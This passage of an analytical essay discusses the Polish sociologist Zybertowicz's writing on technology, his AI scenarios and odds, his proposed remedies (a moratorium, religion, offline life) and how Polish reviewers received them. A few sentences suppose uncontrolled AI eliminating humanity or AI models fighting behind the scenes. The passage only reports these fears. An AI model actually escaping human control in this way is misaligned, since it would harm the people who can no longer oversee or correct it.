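The book's forecast follows from these two kinds of power. Near the end, Zybertowicz writes that many of the fears in the book come from seeing technoscience prepare a radical rebuilding of the framework in which humanity has changed for thousands of years (p. 440). He expects that humanity will be unable to regulate the new forms or keep up with them intellectually. He then names three possible directions (p. 441). The first is chaotic upheaval in the structure of society, along with a flourishing of transhumanism, the programme of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. The second is new kinds of authoritarianism, probably combining power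 with and without a subject. The third is a Singularity, a supposed point after which machine intelligence develops beyond human understanding and control, and here he can't rule out physical extermination.

About ten years later, Zybertowicz drew up a new list in *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* ("What the 21st Century Is and Will Be in the Field of New Technologies"). The essay is undated, but it belongs to the 500th issue of the weekly *Teologia Polityczna Co Tydzień*, which seems to date from around the turn of 2025 and 2026. *Urodziny „Teologii Politycznej Co Tydzień”* describes a celebration on 12 January of the 500 issues and the weekly's tenth birthday, and Gawin, in *Niepewna epoka, czyli XXI wiek w polityce*, an essay in the same issue, remarks that only twenty-five years of the century have passed.

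Artificial intelligence (AI) now runs through every scenario. People expected AI to solve humanity's hardest problems, Zybertowicz writes, but it may become the greatest multiplier of other threats. He gives subjective odds:

- A hard and painful path to human well-being, at about 3%. Critical thinking doesn't bring it about. Wars, epidemics and financial collapses with millions of victims finally persuade governments to regulate, and he imagines a United Nations treaty on AI ethics in 2035.
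- Digital authoritarianism, at around 60%. Technological booms alternate with regional collapse, China exports its model of control, and the United States adapts it in the name of security.
- The elimination or far-reaching dehumanisation of humanity by uncontrolled AI. He considers the probability impossible to estimate, but much higher than 3%.

The middle scenario now combines the upheaval and authoritarianism of 2015, and the Singularity has become the last scenario. Two kinds of power are still blended, and by the end of the century in the middle scenario, nobody knows whether wicked oligarchs are ruling or AI models are fighting one another behind the scenes. The good outcome is new, but at 3% it barely changes the overall outlook.

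If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the last must have a probability of about 37%, so he has implied an estimate for it whether or not he meant to. If they don't, he has left out less dramatic futures that might well be better, such as muddling through with patchy regulation. He gives no method for the figures, so readers can learn little from them except how worried he is.

A larger change is that the essay treats the loss of understanding as something that has already happened, while the book treated it as a possibility. According to the essay, civilisation can no longer recognise and solve its own problems because information technology has degraded the environment in which people learn about the world. He calls the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history that actively hinders people from seeing what it is. He says institutions can no longer make this diagnosis,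 though a few individuals still can. This protects his argument from the obvious objection that he is making such a diagnosis himself, but it also makes the argument difficult to test, because he could count disagreement from a parliament or an academy of sciences as a symptom.

The essay also contains a better answer to Ridley than anything in the chapter on automation. Zybertowicz worries about AI partly because no one knows what it may evolve into, and partly because no one knows how to stop the digital arms race. The second worry has since become more prominent. In September 2026, *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital Plague"), which he wrote with Katarzyna Zybertowicz, compared the shock that poorly controlled AI might cause with the Black Death, and named a technological race without sufficient safeguards as the greatest threat (Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz, 2026). Companies and governments in such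 a race may understand the danger quite well and still carry on, because whoever stops alone gives the lead to a rival.

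## The proposed remedies and the response in Poland

Most of the book's remedies are changes in what people believe and respect. Zybertowicz proposed the practical measures, such as a halt to new technology, in later interviews, although Magala thinks the authors already knew that their diagnosis implied such measures.

### Taking science off its pedestal

Zybertowicz's first remedy is to question the prestige of science, using the part of the Enlightenment he would keep, reason's right to question itself (p. 431). According to Magala, Zybertowicz regards the Enlightenment as a kind of religion of reason, with its own cult of experts, and wants people to stop treating scientific knowledge as sacred. If scientific reason grew out of culture, as Hayek held, its claim to lead that culture needs to be defended like any other claim. Magala goes further in his paraphrase and calls faith in science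 as superstitious as faith in spells, ghosts and exorcisms.

That comparison goes too far. A patient who takes a vaccine on a doctor's word relies on faith in the sense that he hasn't read the trials. But other people have read them and can publish the results if the vaccine fails, while nobody runs such trials for exorcisms. The demand makes more sense when experts go beyond their findings. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but has no special authority on whether preventing them is worth a lost year of lessons.

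According to Magala, the authors also rely on democratic co-government as the only tool that can stop alliances of business and politics from using electronic networks to monopolise power, and they want people to resist authoritarian controls even when governments cite terrorism to justify them. This hope is reasonable, but Zybertowicz himself suspects that "the people" can no longer control "the elites" (p. 398). If he is right, the authors would first have to explain how to restore that control.

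The book's last sentence gives sociologists the task of identifying the mechanisms of the social game in order to save "what is human" in our world (p. 452). Magala reads the final paragraph as a dream of "proactive social engineering", perhaps the most sweeping in Polish sociology since Adam Podgórecki, who developed a theory of how to use social science for planned change. Such a dream would clash with Hayek's warning against designing whole social orders and with Gurtowski's advice that sociologists should give up such designs. But the task in the last sentence is only to identify mechanisms, which is closer to diagnosis than to engineering, so part of the ambition may be Magala's own.

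### The argument for religion

The book's second main thesis is that society needs religion. In Magala's summary, Zybertowicz and his colleagues consider religious life, church ties and attention to transcendent values necessary for mental balance and minimum decency in society, though they do not think religion has a monopoly on explaining what is good. Religion gives people occasions to weigh their own conduct against their values, and its codes give them criteria for judging what others do. The authors think these habits maintain a society's moral framework.

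This is a claim about what religion does, and an atheist could accept it. Zybertowicz's own position is not far from atheism. In *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("The War You Can't See?"), a review of one of his later books, Rosińska (2023) reports that he considers himself a "Catholic agnostic". In that later book he argued that Christianity took shape over a long cultural evolution and stores many generations' experience of the world and human limits, some of it unspoken. Hayek, also an agnostic, had argued that religions helped societies keep useful customs whose purpose nobody understood.

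The weak point of the thesis is the word "necessary". The Czech Republic is one of the least religious countries in Europe and one of the safer ones. A defender could reply that the Czechs still benefit from a Christian inheritance, and perhaps they do. But unless the defender can say roughly when that benefit should end, no secular society could count against the thesis, however decent it was.

The argument from evolution doesn't single out Christianity, since Hinduism has also lasted a very long time. The argument gives good reason to hesitate before scrapping an old custom, but less reason to expect that customs which suited farming villages will help a teenager who has a phone.

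Religion is also hard to recommend for its effects, since people who went to confession because a sociologist told them it stabilised society would probably do little to make society more stable. Zybertowicz seems to see this problem. In the later book he said that only communal reflexes can reverse the damage, and that making them last requires "supernatural legitimation". It is hard for an agnostic to supply that legitimation, even one who sees the need for it.

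Zybertowicz's more specific proposal, Leszczyński reports, is to use Christian anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is, as the "point of support" (p. 450) when science and technology reach too far into people's lives. Leszczyński explains that this account centres on the dignity of the person. That principle would partly fill a gap in the book, which has no test for distinguishing the core of humanity from mere habit. If every person has dignity regardless of their abilities or usefulness, a company may not treat its customers as material to program. The principle is less helpful for deciding which everyday tasks people should refuse to automate.

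A follower of Kant could reach the same ban on programming customers without Christianity, because Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Kuziak criticises another Polish writer, Paweł Lisicki, for tracing instrumental reason (reasoning only about efficient means) to the Enlightenment while leaving out Kant's "kingdom of ends". Since the Enlightenment already had its own version of dignity in Kant, Zybertowicz would have to show why the Christian version holds up better if his argument relies on dignity.

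Leszczyński bases an ethic on Zybertowicz's proposal. He borrows four attitudes from Karol Wojtyła, the philosopher who became Pope John Paul II: solidarity and protest, which are authentic, and conformism and avoidance, which are not. Solidarity means looking for the truth together and following it, and protest opposes an evil, never a person. Leszczyński is thinking partly of people who improve search algorithms in good faith while their employers or sponsors pursue other aims. A conformist in such a company would keep quiet, and an avoider might ask for a transfer. Solidarity would mean telling users what the system does, and protest would mean refusing to build it.

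This gives individuals a course of action, which the book largely fails to offer, though a company can usually replace one engineer who refuses. Leszczyński expects lasting change to come only through culture, above all through upbringing, which starts in the family. But his ethic requires more than that religion be useful. It assumes that there is a truth about the human person and that people can find it together. Zybertowicz's thesis about moral order doesn't depend on that assumption, and his 1995 constructivism would make it hard for him to accept.

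### The moratorium and life offline

Magala writes that the Toruń sociologists are not afraid to conclude from their diagnosis that the growth of knowledge and technology should be slowed. On this view, people should not assume that every advance is desirable, and may reject some after reflection.

Zybertowicz was much more definite in the undated interview with Domarecki. He said that, in light of the book's analyses, a technological moratorium is indispensable for slowing social change. He wanted people to stop worshipping innovation and often to see it as a curse, because it breaks up value chains and social ties. He was thinking mainly of the spread of the Internet into everyday objects and the growing complexity that comes with it.

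He also called for institutions and areas of activity that deliberately stay offline, and for a fashion for offline living similar to the slow-living movement. He thought sturdy enclaves like these would soften the effects of automation, digitisation and "hybridisation", which he did not define. He claimed only that such measures could partly restrain and regulate the harmful processes.

A moratorium would be much harder to achieve than the offline measures, because it works only if nearly everyone joins. A school can ban phones, and a hospital can practise working on paper in case its computers fail, without agreement from other countries. Offline practice would also preserve skills that automation weakens, as it did with the airline pilots. One encouraging precedent for a moratorium dates from 1974, when leading molecular biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined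 DNA from different organisms. Researchers resumed them the next year under safety rules. But that pause had a clear purpose and covered only a few techniques in a small number of laboratories. Zybertowicz did not tell Domarecki which technologies should stop first, who would enforce the halt or what would end it.

Stylec asks two questions about neuroscience that apply to any moratorium. The first is whether the field grows because earlier science and technology led to it, or because of intellectual and political choices and the interests of researchers. If choices drive it, people can choose differently, but if each discovery more or less forces the next, a halt would only postpone later discoveries. Zybertowicz's remarks lean towards the more pessimistic answer, since he told Domarecki that technology has become an almost independent entity whose dynamics escape human control. He added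 a question mark to "almost", however, and his moratorium could work only if people still have some control over technology.

Her other question is on what moral grounds politicians could restrict neuroscience. She leaves it open, but her article shows why it is difficult. She mentions the hope that brain technology offers to people with Parkinson's disease or after a stroke. A general halt would harm these patients, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify it to them unless it exempted their treatments.

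Stylec considers the book's pessimism debatable, but she thinks the fear that people will soon become superfluous has some basis and deserves a broad and careful discussion. She also cites a 2015 open letter that proposes a different remedy, from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories, who included researchers at Google and Microsoft, asked for more work on making AI reliable and beneficial. They wanted to change the direction of research rather than its speed. This would not satisfy Zybertowicz, who worries that society can't keep up with new inventions, even beneficial ones.

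### Left-wing or right-wing?

Magala and Kuziak place the book on opposite sides of politics. Magala distinguishes three waves in the criticism of naive faith in progress. Left-wing philosophers such as Adorno and Horkheimer began the first in the first half of the twentieth century. Writers with existentialist leanings followed, such as the Polish novelist Witold Gombrowicz, from whom Magala took the title of his review. The third wave consists of social scientists who want to rescue democracy from secret services and corporate cynicism. Magala includes Zybertowicz in this wave, along with the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin, who warned of an "inverted totalitarianism" in the United States. He considers Zybertowicz's criticism close to that of the Frankfurt School, the circle around Adorno and Horkheimer. Magala held a research fellowship in Frankfurt among the colleagues of Jürgen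 Habermas, the school's best-known heir, so he would have noticed the resemblance.

Kuziak places the book in the anti-Enlightenment writing that developed in Poland after 1989, mainly on the right. He considers it one of the scholarly works of this kind and a successor to Zdzisław Krasnodębski's *Upadek idei postępu* ("The Fall of the Idea of Progress", 1991), but adds that in places it reads more like journalism than a scholarly dissertation. He gives no examples, but he may have meant passages like those in the neuroscience chapters, where Magala complains that proof is missing.

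Both placements have good support because the two readers look at different parts of the book. Zybertowicz attacks people and firms that the left often criticises, such as Google and the companies that avoided tax through Luxembourg, but he proposes a remedy familiar from the right, which Kuziak describes as a Christian metaphysics that would let people rebuild their agency. Kuziak remarks that right-wing criticism of modernity often converges with left-wing criticism, although he finds the left's version much more interesting.

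The comparison with the Frankfurt School holds only in part. Kuziak complains that Polish critics have read *Dialectic of Enlightenment* superficially, since Adorno and Horkheimer treated the Enlightenment as a self-critical project that still offers hope. Zybertowicz comes close to this view when he defends reason's right to question itself, but he differs from them in looking to Christianity for support.

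Kuziak also sees a two-part paradox in rejecting both the Enlightenment and postmodernism. First, these critics blame the Enlightenment for postmodernism, its apparent opposite. They sometimes explain postmodernism as an irrational reaction to extreme rationalism. The explanation is at least consistent, since a person can dislike both a cause and its effect, but it needs historical evidence.

The second part of Kuziak's criticism is more damaging. Critics of the Enlightenment often write in a postmodern way themselves, telling stories for their effect rather than their truth. Kuziak's clearest examples are the Catholic magazine *Fronda* and the poet Jarosław Marek Rymkiewicz, not Zybertowicz. But Zybertowicz is open to a similar charge, because in 1995 he denied that researchers find a world that already has a definite shape. That view has much in common with the postmodernism he attacks,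 and only his minimal realism distinguishes the two.

Kuziak ends by calling part of this literature derivative, anachronistic and marked by a fear of understanding the present. He exempts the scholarly works, so it would be unfair to quote this as his verdict on the Toruń book. But his general questions do apply to it. He asks whether scientific and technical progress causes our troubles, or whether the blame lies with worldviews that have taken over progress, above all neoliberalism. The Luxembourg tax deals fit the second explanation better.

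Kuziak also helps explain why most of the book's Polish readers have been friendly. He argues that Poland worked through the criticism of the Enlightenment thoroughly without having had a strong Enlightenment, and that it has no defender of the Enlightenment on the scale of the American psychologist Steven Pinker. The title metaphor spread among the conservatives around the Kraków journal *Pressje*. Kuziak sees it in the background of their "innovative conservatism", which would let Poland modernise while guarding against a scientific and technological dystopia. He considers this approach far more interesting than lamenting modern decline.

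Magala's own verdict is warm. He calls the task on p. 452 ambitious but not mad or eccentric, and thinks it can be achieved, though not at once. He suggests it might take a combination of a political party, a social movement and a school of research, which he calls a "truly civic platform". This looks like a joke about Civic Platform, the party Polish voters had removed from power the year before.

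### *Cyber kontra real* and later

In 2022, Zybertowicz returned to the remedies in *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce* ("Cyber versus Real: Civilisation in a Techno-Trap"), a 344-page conversation with Jarema Piekutowski. Teologia Polityczna's announcement of the book includes two endorsements. In one, Rafał Woś puts Zybertowicz in the top league of European intellectuals. In the other, a writer who calls Zybertowicz "Father" says the book is generally fine but adds that he doesn't get everything.

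Rosińska, a media scholar who works on countering disinformation, describes Piekutowski as a moderate enthusiast for technology and Zybertowicz as only an apparent technosceptic. Zybertowicz still proposes the moratorium, now calling it the Great Slowdown. He says it would give humanity time to find out what is really happening to the world, and that without it nobody can stop the decline of liberal democracy. He does not want to stop all development. He compares society to the human body, whose memory and bones work only within certain limits, and argues that if technology shifts too many limits at once, other processes fall out of step and people understand even less.

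He doubts that scientific analysis and democratic negotiation will bring about the slowdown. He thinks someone would first have to use AI to start an "irresponsible little war" that killed a larger share of people than the coronavirus did. This is hard to reconcile with the trust in democracy that Magala found in the 2015 book. The forecast is also doubtful, because disasters often speed technology up. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb, and the pandemic moved schools and offices online within weeks.

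The culprits have also changed somewhat. In 2015 Zybertowicz worried about both elites and systems that no one directs. In 2022 he talks of "CyberLords" and says that the leaders of the big technology companies want to be gods. He also wonders whether liberal democracy is in crisis because ethnic, cultural and religious diversity has passed the right level, and complains that the "gender revolution" complicates everyday life. These passages are closer to the right-wing writing that Kuziak describes than anything Magala quotes from the earlier book.

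Zybertowicz still looks to Christianity, but he thinks the Church fails to see what new technologies do to people. He wants mature priests who will risk a "flirtation with the devil" by getting to know these technologies. He now also puts much of his hope in conscience, which he calls a diagnostic and warning device built into our minds. Conscience could help people grasp why they need the slowdown. But if believers and atheists alike have this device, the argument that decency requires religion becomes weaker. He also thinks technology has helped the left half of the brain to dominate, and he expects the intuitive right half to help reawaken conscience. This is a popular simplification of how the brain works, and it is odd that a critic of neuroscience relies on it.

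Because of this faith in conscience, Rosińska doubts that Zybertowicz is a true technosceptic. She considers someone who thinks technology can serve people well to be an enthusiast for human beings, possibly too much of one. Her conclusion fits the label "techno-realist" that he had given himself in 2021, but her reason does not fully support it. A person can believe that conscience could tame technology and still think it probably won't.

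Rosińska complains mainly that the book lacks concrete advice. She finds the idea of slowing down rational, but calls the book's view of how it would happen, and under whose control, rather fantastic. She adds that a teenager who is the only one of their friends to quit social media is cut off from the rest. She therefore suggests adapting the American writer Rod Dreher's "Benedict Option", in which Christians build communities with their own schools and libraries, so that young people have a whole circle of friends and learn to understand cyberspace. This is a more practical plan for offline institutions than Zybertowicz's, at least for families who share the faith.

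His later writing addresses her complaint slightly. In the essay from around the turn of 2025 and 2026, he does name a measure, the United Nations treaty on AI ethics, though he still expects governments to act only after disasters.
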